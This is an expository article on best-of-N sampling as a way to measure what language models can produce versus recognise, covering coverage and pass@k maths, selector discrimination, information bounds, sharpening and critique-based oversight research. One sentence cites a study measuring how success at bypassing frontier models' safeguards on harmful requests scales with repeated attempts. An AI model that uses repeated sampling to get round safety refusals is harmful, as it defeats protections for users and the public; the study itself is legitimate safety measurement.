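# Best-of-N sampling as a test of what generative models can recognise but do not produce

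## What best-of-N sampling is and what it can reveal

Best-of-N sampling means drawing N outputs from a generative model for the same prompt, scoring each, and keeping the one with the highest score. Engineers mostly use it to get better answers. Researchers also use it to test what a model can do, because the procedure leaves the model unchanged. If a language model usually gets a question wrong but a right answer appears among a hundred attempts, the model could already produce that answer.

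A latent capability is an ability that a trained model has but does not show in its ordinary outputs. Elicitation means trying to bring out such abilities without teaching the model anything new. Best-of-N sampling is one of the simplest elicitation techniques, but its results are easy to misread because the scorer can add information that the model lacks.

### From probabilities to a single answer

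A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and it does so one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a number, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

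$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A decoding method then picks tokens from these probabilities. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, and sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. The decoder divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature close to 0 gives greedy decoding, 1 gives the model's own distribution, and anything above 1 flattens the distribution. Many samplers also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for the reasoning model Qwen3 as a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Below, "default decoding" means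 the way a model normally gives its single answer, whether greedily or by one random sample.

A model can give a good answer a fair share of the probability and still not produce it. If right answers hold a quarter of the probability, a single random sample has a three in four chance of being wrong. Greedy decoding can miss a right answer even when it is the most likely answer overall. For example, a reply might start with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, the probability splits evenly between two wrong answers, so each has a total probability of 0.3. After B, the right answer has probability 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more likely first token, so it gives a wrong answer every time the question is repeated.

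A more thorough search for the most probable output would fix this toy example, but it doesn't work in general. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is very unlike a typical run. They also cite work on machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string.

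Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, give an example from Google's PaLM-2 Large. The model was asked the price of 16 glasses when one glass costs 5 dollars and every second glass costs 60 per cent of that. The right answer is 64 dollars, but greedy decoding gave 60. Wang and Zhou then made the model start from each of its next most probable first tokens and continue greedily. Several of these paths also ended in 60, but the path from the tenth-ranked token included the working and ended in 64.

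*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) also found that when the top-ranked path for a school mathematics question was wrong, the next few paths were mostly wrong too, and correct ones became common only further down the list. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a substantial fraction of failures under greedy decoding are "collapsed failures", in which the samples include a correct line of reasoning that greedy decoding prunes. That fraction must depend on the task. Wang and Zhou found fewer worked-out reasoning paths on complex, highly synthetic problems, and concluded that worked examples in the prompt play more of a teaching role there.

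*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether, in such cases, the model rates the right answer as more probable but the decoder fails to find it. The test compares the probability of the model's greedy answer with that of a correct answer written by the researchers. Wang and Zhou's results suggest that the model often does not rate the right answer as more probable. On 100 school mathematics questions, greedy decoding was right 44 per cent of the time. Taking the most probable of ten paths lowered this to 37 per cent, and correcting for length raised it only to 51 per cent. Overall probability was therefore a poor guide to the right answers among the paths.

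### The procedure, with an example

Best-of-N sampling draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $p(\cdot \mid x)$, uses a selector to compute a score $s(x, y_i)$ for each, and returns the $y_i$ with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the score may represent human preference or correctness, and that each further sample brings less improvement than the last. Sun, Haider and colleagues write in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that practical values of N range from 4 to 128, but that matching the best methods that retrain the model may take between 1,000 and 60,000 samples. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computation on a query.

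The table below gives made-up figures for eight sampled answers to the question about the glasses. Two of the eight are right. The answer key gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. The model's own score is the probability of "Yes" as against "No" when the model that produced the answers is shown the question and one of them and asked whether the answer is correct. The reward model is a separate network trained on human ratings to give higher numbers to better answers.

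| Sample | Answer (dollars) | Answer key | Model's own score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 48 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 64 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 60 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.8 |

If the answer key is the selector, samples 3 and 7 tie, and either can be chosen. Selecting by the model's own score gives sample 3, which is correct. The reward model selects sample 6, which is wrong, perhaps because its layout was neat and human raters tend to like that. A majority vote, a related method that counts answers instead of scoring them, would return 60.

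A random pick from these eight samples would be right one time in four, so choosing by the model's own score could easily have succeeded by luck on this one question. Only a gain over the average sample's accuracy, measured across many questions, counts as evidence.

### Where the method comes from

The practice of listing candidates and reordering them began in parsing and speech recognition, before large language models. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, built a program that listed the 50 most probable grammatical trees for a sentence. The top tree scored 0.897 for agreement with handmade trees, while the best tree in the list, chosen by checking against the handmade trees, scored 0.968. Their reranker, a second model trained on labelled sentences, reached 0.910, less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Stiennon, Ouyang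 and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, brought the method to summarisation, ranking up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post with reward models trained on human comparisons. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, drew 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one ranked highest by a verifier, a network trained to predict correctness. They estimated that this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

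### What a gain shows under each kind of selector

A ground-truth checker is a selector that has the right answer or can verify it, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests for a program. A gain with such a checker shows coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Researchers also report this as pass@N. No selector could do better on the same samples, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves the corresponding result, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. But the gain doesn't show whether the model can recognise a correct answer, because the checker identifies it. In the table, 64 was selected because it matched the answer key, and it would have been selected even if the model couldn't tell 64 from 60.

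Guessing can also produce high coverage. In another of Wang and Zhou's tasks, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. Eight coin flips would include the right answer 255 times in 256. Even when the answer is harder to guess, a correct one may come from flawed reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that this was true of some solutions they labelled as correct.

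In own-score selection the score comes from the generating model, through its probabilities, its stated verdict, or a small classifier that reads its internal states. A gain here shows discrimination, meaning that something in the model separates its better outputs from its worse ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this as the generator-discriminator gap, the difference between a model's average answer and the answer that its own judgement picked out of N. Their models had learned to judge from human labels. Wang and Zhou used a score that needed no such training. For each path, they averaged the difference in probability between the model's top two choices for each token of the final answer. Picking the path with the largest average gave 72 per cent on the mathematics questions and 95 per cent on the birth years,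 against 44 and 57 per cent for greedy decoding.

That is good evidence that the model's probabilities contained information which its default answers did not use. It is less clear what kind of information this was. On the first 100 mathematics questions, 88 per cent of the highest-scoring paths contained written-out reasoning, so the score may have been picking out worked solutions rather than correct ones. The paths also came from branching at the first token, not from ordinary sampling. On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, rose from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent with ten random samples and a majority vote. It reached 25.1 per cent with first-token branching and the confidence score, which here was also summed across the paths that gave the same answer. Because the two methods differ in how they draw candidates as well as how they choose among them, the comparison does not show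 that the selector produced the whole gain.

When a separately trained reward model selects the best sample, the result depends on both models. The generator has to produce the right answer, but the reward model may recognise it thanks to labels that the generator never had. The two contributions can be separated by holding the generator fixed and changing the selector. Stiennon and colleagues did this with samples from a single summarisation model, so any difference in quality must come from the selectors. When they selected by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality as judged by people peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than when they selected by their reward models.

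Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Even a verifier much smaller than its generator helped considerably, so they suggested that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. If so, a gain from such a verifier is much better evidence of what the generator can produce than of either model's understanding of the mathematics. They also found that accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 samples, as the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is reward over-optimisation, in which strong selection on an imperfect score raises the score while true quality falls.

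### Two ways to fail when asked directly

People use the phrase "fails when asked directly" for two different failures. A model may fail to produce the right answer to a question, or it may fail to judge an answer correctly when shown one and asked in words whether it is correct.

The table shows both failures. Six of the eight samples are wrong, so the model usually fails to produce 64. It also scores every sample above one half, so if a user asked for the likelier verdict, "Yes" or "No", it would answer "Yes" all eight times and be wrong six times. Yet the two correct answers have the two highest scores. A stated verdict loses this ranking, so it matters that Saunders and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead.

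The two failures also need different explanations. When a model fails to produce an answer that it can pick out of a list, the usual explanation is that checking is easier than producing, as it is for people with a crossword or a sudoku. Saunders and colleagues make the same point by comparison with complexity theory, where verifying a solution can be easier than finding one. This does not explain why the stated verdict can be wrong when the ranking is right, because the model is judging in both cases and only the way of reading its judgement differs.

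So a gain from best-of-N sampling may reflect what the generator can produce, what the selector can recognise, or the number of attempts. When does the gap between a model's default answer and its selected answer show an ability the model has but does not use?

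## What the arithmetic of selection permits one to infer

When a correct answer appears among N samples, we can use a few short formulas to calculate how much of that success the number of attempts explains and how much the selector could have added.

### Coverage

Suppose that each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single sample is then wrong with probability $1-p$, and all N are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one is right, which is the coverage for that question, is

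$$C_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $N = 100$ this comes to 63 per cent, so a model that is wrong 99 times in 100 will still produce at least one right answer in most batches of a hundred. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how widely $p$ can vary within one benchmark. It includes three programming problems that Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. By the formula, a hundred samples would include a correct solution to the hardest problem about 39 per cent of the time, and to each of the other two almost always.

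The value of $p$ depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model and the prompt. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for coverage over 100 samples, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied. A coverage figure may therefore come from a different output distribution than the one that gives the model's best single answers.

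Researchers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of samples. They could draw k samples per problem and check whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c right ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples, out of the n, that contain no right answer. They used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

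Putting the observed success rate $c/n$ straight into the coverage formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The curve $(1-p)^k$ is steeper at small $p$, so underestimating $p$ raises the computed failure rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. With one right answer in ten samples and $k = 5$, this substitution gives 41 per cent, while the unbiased formula gives 50 per cent.

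The estimator also assumes independent attempts, and ten tests of the same program are only one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, calls it a category error to set n to the number of test cases run on one program.

### What zero successes rule out

If a thousand samples contain no right answer, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below about 0.3 per cent, because at $p = 0.003$ a thousand samples would all fail just under 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, when every sample fails, the upper limit on $p$ at this confidence is 3 divided by the number of samples.

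This does not show that the model cannot produce the answer. If $p$ were 0.2 per cent, the first thousand samples would all fail about 14 per cent of the time, and the next thousand would have an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one right answer. The limit also applies only to the question sampled. If a thousand failures came from ten samples on each of 100 questions, they would put the average $p$ below 0.3 per cent, but the ten failures on any one question would only show that its $p$ is below about 26 per cent.

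In principle $p$ is almost never zero. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every finite answer will eventually appear. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a paper on the limits of reasoning models, points out that as $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which $p$ is above zero. It proposes reporting the share of problems on which $p$ reaches a threshold τ, for a range of thresholds, and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares. The weights shift towards low thresholds as $k$ grows. At $k = 100$ the average threshold is about 1 per cent, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether the model succeeds at least occasionally. A claim that a model "can" solve a problem therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

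### When questions differ in difficulty

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so average accuracy doesn't determine coverage. If average accuracy is 1 per cent and N is 100, coverage is 63 per cent when every question has $p = 0.01$, but only 10 per cent when a tenth of the questions have $p = 0.1$ and the rest have $p = 0$. For a given average, coverage is highest when all the questions are equally hard.

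The mix also changes how fast coverage grows. On one question the failure rate falls exponentially, so with $p = 0.5$ each extra sample halves it. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the average failure rate is $1/(N+1)$, and halving it takes about twice as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this contrast in real data. It measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. This quantity fell exponentially on each problem but followed a power law on average, both for the Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems and for frontier systems under repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on 159 harmful requests. The cause was a long tail of problems with very small success rates. Llama 3 8B had no such tail on the harmful requests, and its average did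 not follow a power law.

When coverage keeps rising between a hundred and a thousand samples, most of the new successes come from questions that the model answers correctly perhaps once in several hundred attempts. Whether this counts as ability depends on how often guessing would succeed.

### Why equal discrimination gives unequal gains

Coverage depends only on the generator. The simplest case with a selector is choosing the better of two samples for one question, and its accuracy follows from the definitions alone.

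Let $a$ be the chance that the selector scores a right answer above a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Both samples are right with probability $p^2$, and then either choice is right. Exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the selector picks it with probability $a$. If both are wrong, the choice is wrong too. The accuracy is therefore

$$A_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$$

A random pick from the pair is right with probability $p$. Subtracting this leaves the gain from selection:

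$$A_2 - p = 2p(1-p)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The quantity $a$ is a standard measure of discrimination, usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses it to evaluate verifiers. The value of $a$ is 0.5 for a selector that chooses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the gain for several values of $p$.

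| Chance that one sample is right | Gain with a = 0.8 (points) | Gain with a perfect selector (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.40 | 14.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.50 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The selector in the middle column discriminates equally well in every row, but its gain is five times larger at $p = 0.4$ than at $p = 0.95$, because few pairs are mixed when nearly all samples are right. Comparing raw gains can therefore rank two selectors in the wrong order. If one model has $p = 0.4$ and gains 5 points while another has $p = 0.95$ and gains 2.9, solving the formula for $a$ gives 0.60 for the first and 0.80 for the second. For the same reason, a generator-discriminator gap that shrinks as models improve need not mean that they have become worse at judging.

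When $p$ varies across questions, the formula holds for each question separately, and the benchmark's gain is the average of these gains. This is smaller than the gain the formula gives for the average $p$. With an average accuracy of 40 per cent and $a = 0.8$, the gain is 14.4 points if every question has $p = 0.4$, but 9 points if half have $p = 0.1$ and half have $p = 0.7$. If the model is always right on 40 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the others, even a perfect selector produces no gain.

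Pooling the answers to all the questions before computing AUROC causes a different error. A score could have one high value for every answer to an easy question and one low value for every answer to a hard one. On the benchmark with $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.7$, its pooled AUROC would be 0.81, because most right answers belong to easy questions. But best-of-2 would gain nothing from the score, because it is the same for every answer to a given question. A high pooled AUROC can therefore show that a model recognises hard questions without showing that it recognises right answers.

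For larger N, one pairwise figure is no longer enough, because the highest score among a hundred samples depends on how often a wrong answer gets an unusually high score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a sampling method's shortfall depends on the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers the verifier accepts against the share of wrong ones. When right answers are rare, even a low rate of accepting wrong ones limits accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a verifier that accepts or rejects each sample and a system that returns a random accepted one. In this model, on a question with $p = 0.01$, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones can never push accuracy much above 50 per cent, although coverage approaches 100 per cent as N grows.

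### Guessing with an answer key

When a question has few possible answers, a small number of random guesses will probably include the right one. Five coin flips include the right answer to a yes/no question 96.9 per cent of the time, and four random picks from a four-option question include it 68.4 per cent of the time. If an answer key then selects the right guess, these percentages become the scores, even though the guesses were made without using the question. Without the key, an answer chosen from the coin flips would be right half the time, however many flips there were.

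Any coverage result therefore needs a guessing baseline at the same N. If a guesser is right with probability $g$ on each attempt, the baseline is $1-(1-g)^N$. When the selector has no access to the right answers, the baseline is still the average accuracy of the samples.

$g$ is hard to choose. It equals one divided by the number of options only if nothing in the question helps the guesser. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that also covers clues such as surface features of the task and common values for a well-known quantity. Under this rubric, the problem is minimal when the expected pass rate from guessing is low, for example below 10 per cent. That limit is sensible for one attempt but far too loose for a hundred, where even a 1 per cent chance of guessing right on each attempt gives 63 per cent coverage.

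A model's guesses also may not be independent. A model that always chose option C would have 25 per cent coverage at any N if the right answers were evenly spread, while one that gave four different answers in four attempts would have 100 per cent. Neither would need any knowledge of the subject, so the figure of 68.4 per cent, which assumes independent guesses, is a reference point and not an upper limit on what guessing can achieve.

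A simple remedy is to leave out questions with few possible answers. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training models on questions they generate themselves, excluded pure multiple-choice benchmarks from its pass@k study for this reason. Another remedy is to require repeated correct answers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten. The same guesser has an 89 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

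Requiring consistency protects against guessing, but it would also hide the abilities that best-of-N sampling is supposed to find, which by definition don't show up in most answers. On an open question, it is better to compare the model's success rate with that of blind guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that is wrong on 19 attempts out of 20 is still right fifty times as often as a blind guesser.

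### How much a choice can add

The same comparison can be put in bits, the unit of information in which one yes/no choice counts as one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits from the verifier. If $V$ is the verifier, $C$ the set of candidates and $K$ the position of the chosen one, then

$$I(V; C_K \mid C) \le I(V; K \mid C) \le H(K \mid C) \le \log_2 N$$

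Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The chosen candidate depends only on the set and the position, so it can't reveal more about the verifier than the position does. A position that takes at most N values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 3 bits for 8 samples and about 6.6 for 100.

Whether the selector's contribution is large depends on how much information the answer contains. A yes/no answer is one bit, so an answer key can supply all of it by choosing between two samples that differ. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10 bits. If the model gives the right number a probability of 0.01, picking it out takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, and the model's own probabilities account for the other 3.3. A working program of several hundred tokens contains far more information than the few bits the selector supplies,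 so nearly all of the program must have come from the generator.

The limit applies to each question and covers only the choice among candidates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that it does not count information from full scores or from earlier decisions that used the labels. For example, researchers who try several temperatures or prompts and keep the one that scores best on the test questions pass extra information from the answer key to the result.

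Divergence measures the effect of selection in another way, by how far the selected outputs move from the model's original distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made each one. The usual formula for best-of-N comes from ranking outputs by score. Let $u$ be the share of the model's probability on outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the divergence between the two distributions is

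$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Many papers used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the model's original distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The proof assumes independent samples from one distribution, a finite number of possible outputs for each prompt, and a different score for every output. The logarithm is natural, so the bound is in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. For 100 samples it is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits.

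The bound is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that the N samples rarely include duplicates. It can be far off when answers are short. In an example by Beirami and colleagues, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. They saw the same pattern with a real model on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, where the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

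An answer key gives every right answer the same score, so it doesn't meet the condition that scores be distinct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states the bound for a version of best-of-N that breaks ties at random. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until an output reaches a set score, and show that its divergence is $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the probability that one sample reaches it. With an answer key and $p = 0.01$, the divergence is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, the same amount that it took to pick out the right number above.

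Selection also cannot return anything the model did not sample. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes this as preserving the support of the original distribution. This guarantee is weak because an unrestricted sampler gives every finite text some probability.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that when the same score is used to select and judge outputs, the best of $N$ samples beats a fresh sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. Even random scores reach this limit. With $N = 4$, the chosen output would have a higher random score than a fresh one 80 per cent of the time while being no better in any other way. A published gain therefore counts as evidence only if it is measured by something other than the selecting score.

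### Sharpening: selection by the model's own score

Own-score selection can improve a model's answers even though it uses no answer key. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a model's own outputs cannot create information that the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a computational explanation for the improvement. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. A good answer can therefore be implicit in the model's probabilities and still be hard to reach by ordinary decoding.

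"Sharpening" here means any process that shifts a model towards responses that score highly by its own measure of certainty. In the simplest version, the measure is the log-probability of the whole response, and best-of-N sampling approximates the sharpened model.

In the toy example given earlier, the right answer was the most probable, at 0.36, but greedy decoding always missed it. Keeping the most probable of ten samples returns the right answer whenever it appears among them, which is 98.8 per cent of the time. But if the probabilities of the right answer and one of the wrong ones were swapped, the same procedure would return that wrong answer 98.8 per cent of the time. Sharpening makes the model more likely to give the answer it already rates highest, so it improves accuracy only if that answer tends to be right.

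Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if its probability is above one half, but can miss it otherwise. Sampling can help in those cases if the response is probable enough to be drawn. They measure this by taking one divided by the probability of the model's most probable response and averaging over prompts. They call this average "coverage" too, although it concerns the most probable response, whether or not that response is correct. They prove that, for the hardest families of models, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. In the worst case, the average grows exponentially with the length of the response.

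To test the theory, they drew up to 50 samples per question from seven models on six tasks, including school and competition mathematics, and kept the sample with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved every model on at least one task and at least one model on every task, but some combinations got worse. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy sometimes fell as N increased, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the score favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

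Total probability favours short responses because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. Chen and colleagues had met the same problem with Codex, where choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat a random choice, but choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than random. Both scores come from the same model, so a poor result with one of them doesn't show that the model's probabilities contain nothing useful. But if researchers pick the score by looking at the test results, the answer key has influenced a selection that was meant to depend on the model alone.

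Huang and colleagues also checked whether any of the 50 samples was correct, which gives an upper limit on what selection could achieve. With most models, at least one sample was correct for most questions. The researchers suggest that better self-assessment might bring further gains, which is a reasonable reading for the two mathematics tasks. The other four tasks had yes/no or multiple-choice answers, and 50 random guesses would almost always include the right one, so the upper limit there shows little about what the models know.

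They then fine-tuned models on the responses chosen by log-probability, without using correct answers to choose them. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, improved on its original greedy accuracy by 19 per cent on competition mathematics but by only 2 per cent on school mathematics. These figures are for the best checkpoint in training, and if that checkpoint was chosen by accuracy, the choice used some information from the answer key. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to give more directly some answers it previously reached only through selection.

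### Best-of-N and fine-tuning on bit strings

Unlike sharpening, fine-tuning on correct answers can teach the model something new. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine learning conference AISTATS in 2026) compares it with best-of-N sampling in a simplified mathematical setting. The task is to produce the T-bit string that a target function assigns to each input. Fine-tuning trains a next-bit predictor on n correct strings. Best-of-N leaves the original model unchanged, trains a reward model on n of its outputs, each labelled right or wrong, and uses the reward model to select an answer.

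Their analysis assumes that the original model gives a right response with probability at least α on every input. They choose N so that the chance of finding no right response, $(1-α)^N$, is at most $1/n$, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, this takes about 920 samples per question. Drawing more samples isn't always better, because one term in their error bound shrinks as right responses become more likely to appear, but another grows in proportion to N when the reward model makes mistakes.

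Which method does better depends on whether the predictors available to the learner include the target function. If they do, and the training strings are exactly correct, fine-tuning does better. Its error grows at most with the logarithm of T, whereas the error of best-of-N can grow in proportion to T when only the last bit counts.

If no available predictor matches the target, fine-tuning can fail completely. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with two predictors, one of which would always get the last bit right when generating on its own. Fine-tuning picks the other and scores zero, because it selects for predicting each next bit from a correct string so far, whereas in use the predictor must continue from its own earlier bits, including any mistakes. Best-of-N avoids this because its reward model learns from complete outputs. If the reward model can be accurate enough, best-of-N's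 success rate stays above zero. In an intermediate case, the target is available but the training strings vary at random. Both methods can then succeed, but fine-tuning may need more examples as the strings get longer, while best-of-N does not if the number of possible predictors is finite.

A model's failure to learn from correct examples in fine-tuning doesn't prove that the ability is out of reach. In the two-predictor case, fine-tuning fails even though a predictor that gives the right last bit is available. Both failures of fine-tuning occur in specially constructed cases, however, and the theorems don't establish how often such cases arise with real language models. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with enough training problems, a verifier helped more on school mathematics than fine-tuning alone. Somerstep and colleagues' tentative explanation, based on the theory, is that even the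 175-billion-parameter model in that study may not have been able to fit the training solutions perfectly.

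## Measuring discrimination by the gain from best-of-N

The use of best-of-N to measure discrimination comes from research on human oversight. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI wanted models to help people find flaws in text that takes a long time to check. A model can help only if it can describe the flaws it detects. To see how well their models could do this, they compared three abilities on one scale: writing an answer, telling good answers from poor ones, and explaining what is wrong with a poor one.

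### Three scores for the same model

G is the average quality of a single answer. D is the quality of the answer that the model's discriminator ranks highest out of N. C is the quality of the answer selected using critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the mildest criticism is selected. The G–D gap, D minus G, is the generator-discriminator gap described earlier. The C–D gap, D minus C, is positive when the discriminator's selections are better than those based on critiques.

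The team fine-tuned five pre-trained models of different capability on human examples. Each model learned to answer questions, say whether an answer contained a flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique was helpful, and improve an answer. Because each model learned all these tasks together, the team expected that anything it could use in one task would also be available in the others. The discriminator's score is again the probability of "Yes" versus "No", but here "Yes" means the answer has a flaw, so D keeps the answer with the lowest score.

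The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king. The model's summary put it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. This task has no answer key, so paid labellers judged both the summaries and the critiques. For four synthetic tasks, a program judged the answers and critiques.

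| Task | What the model must produce | What counts as a valid critique | C–D gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | A summary of one aspect of a text | A flaw that a labeller accepts | Positive |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy | Positive |
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its right value | Negative |
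| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or a misordered pair | Negative |
| RACE | Answers to two multiple-choice reading questions | The question answered wrongly and the right option | Negative |

For the synthetic tasks, the models first trained on 100,000 correct solutions. They then also trained on 100,000 judgements, split evenly between right and wrong answers, and on 50,000 critiques. The answers in this second round came from the first-round model of the same size, so models of different sizes saw different data.

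The main results use N = 2, so the outcome depends on a single comparison. With only two samples, the rare answers that a discriminator badly overrates are unlikely to appear.

### Why not simply measure accuracy?

A discriminator could also be tested by how often its "Yes" or "No" is right, but that figure depends on how common flaws are. Labellers found flaws in more than 85 per cent of the weakest model's summaries and in fewer than 70 per cent of the best models'. A discriminator that always answered "Yes" would be right that often without discriminating at all. A useful discriminator would need a different cut-off for each model's outputs. Best-of-N needs no cut-off because it uses only the order of the scores.

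Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model could distinguish between two answers to the same question. A model can raise its accuracy or pooled AUROC over a mixed set of questions by recognising which questions are hard, but this doesn't help with best-of-N, which compares answers to the same question. Best-of-N also works with reward models that learn from preferences and only predict which of two answers is better.

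The generator still has some influence on the gain from best-of-N. In the earlier best-of-2 formula, the gain depends on how often a pair contains one right and one wrong answer.

### Reading the win rate

The team measured quality by ratings from 1 to 7, the share of answers without flaws, and win rate. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the selected answer wins against an ordinary sample from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. An unselected answer scores 50 per cent. They give the maximum win rate as $1-\frac{1}{2N}$, which is 75 per cent for two samples.

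This formula applies when the selected answer is compared with one picked at random from the same N samples. With two samples, the selected answer is compared with itself half the time, which counts as half a win, and beats the other answer half the time, so its win rate is 25 + 50 = 75 per cent. Against a fresh third sample, the highest possible win rate is 67 per cent, from the $N/(N+1)$ bound that Beirami and colleagues proved. Win rates from the two kinds of comparison are therefore not directly comparable.

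When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate $W$ follows from the accuracy $A_D$ of the selected answers and the accuracy $A_G$ of ordinary samples:

$$W = \frac{1 + A_D - A_G}{2}$$

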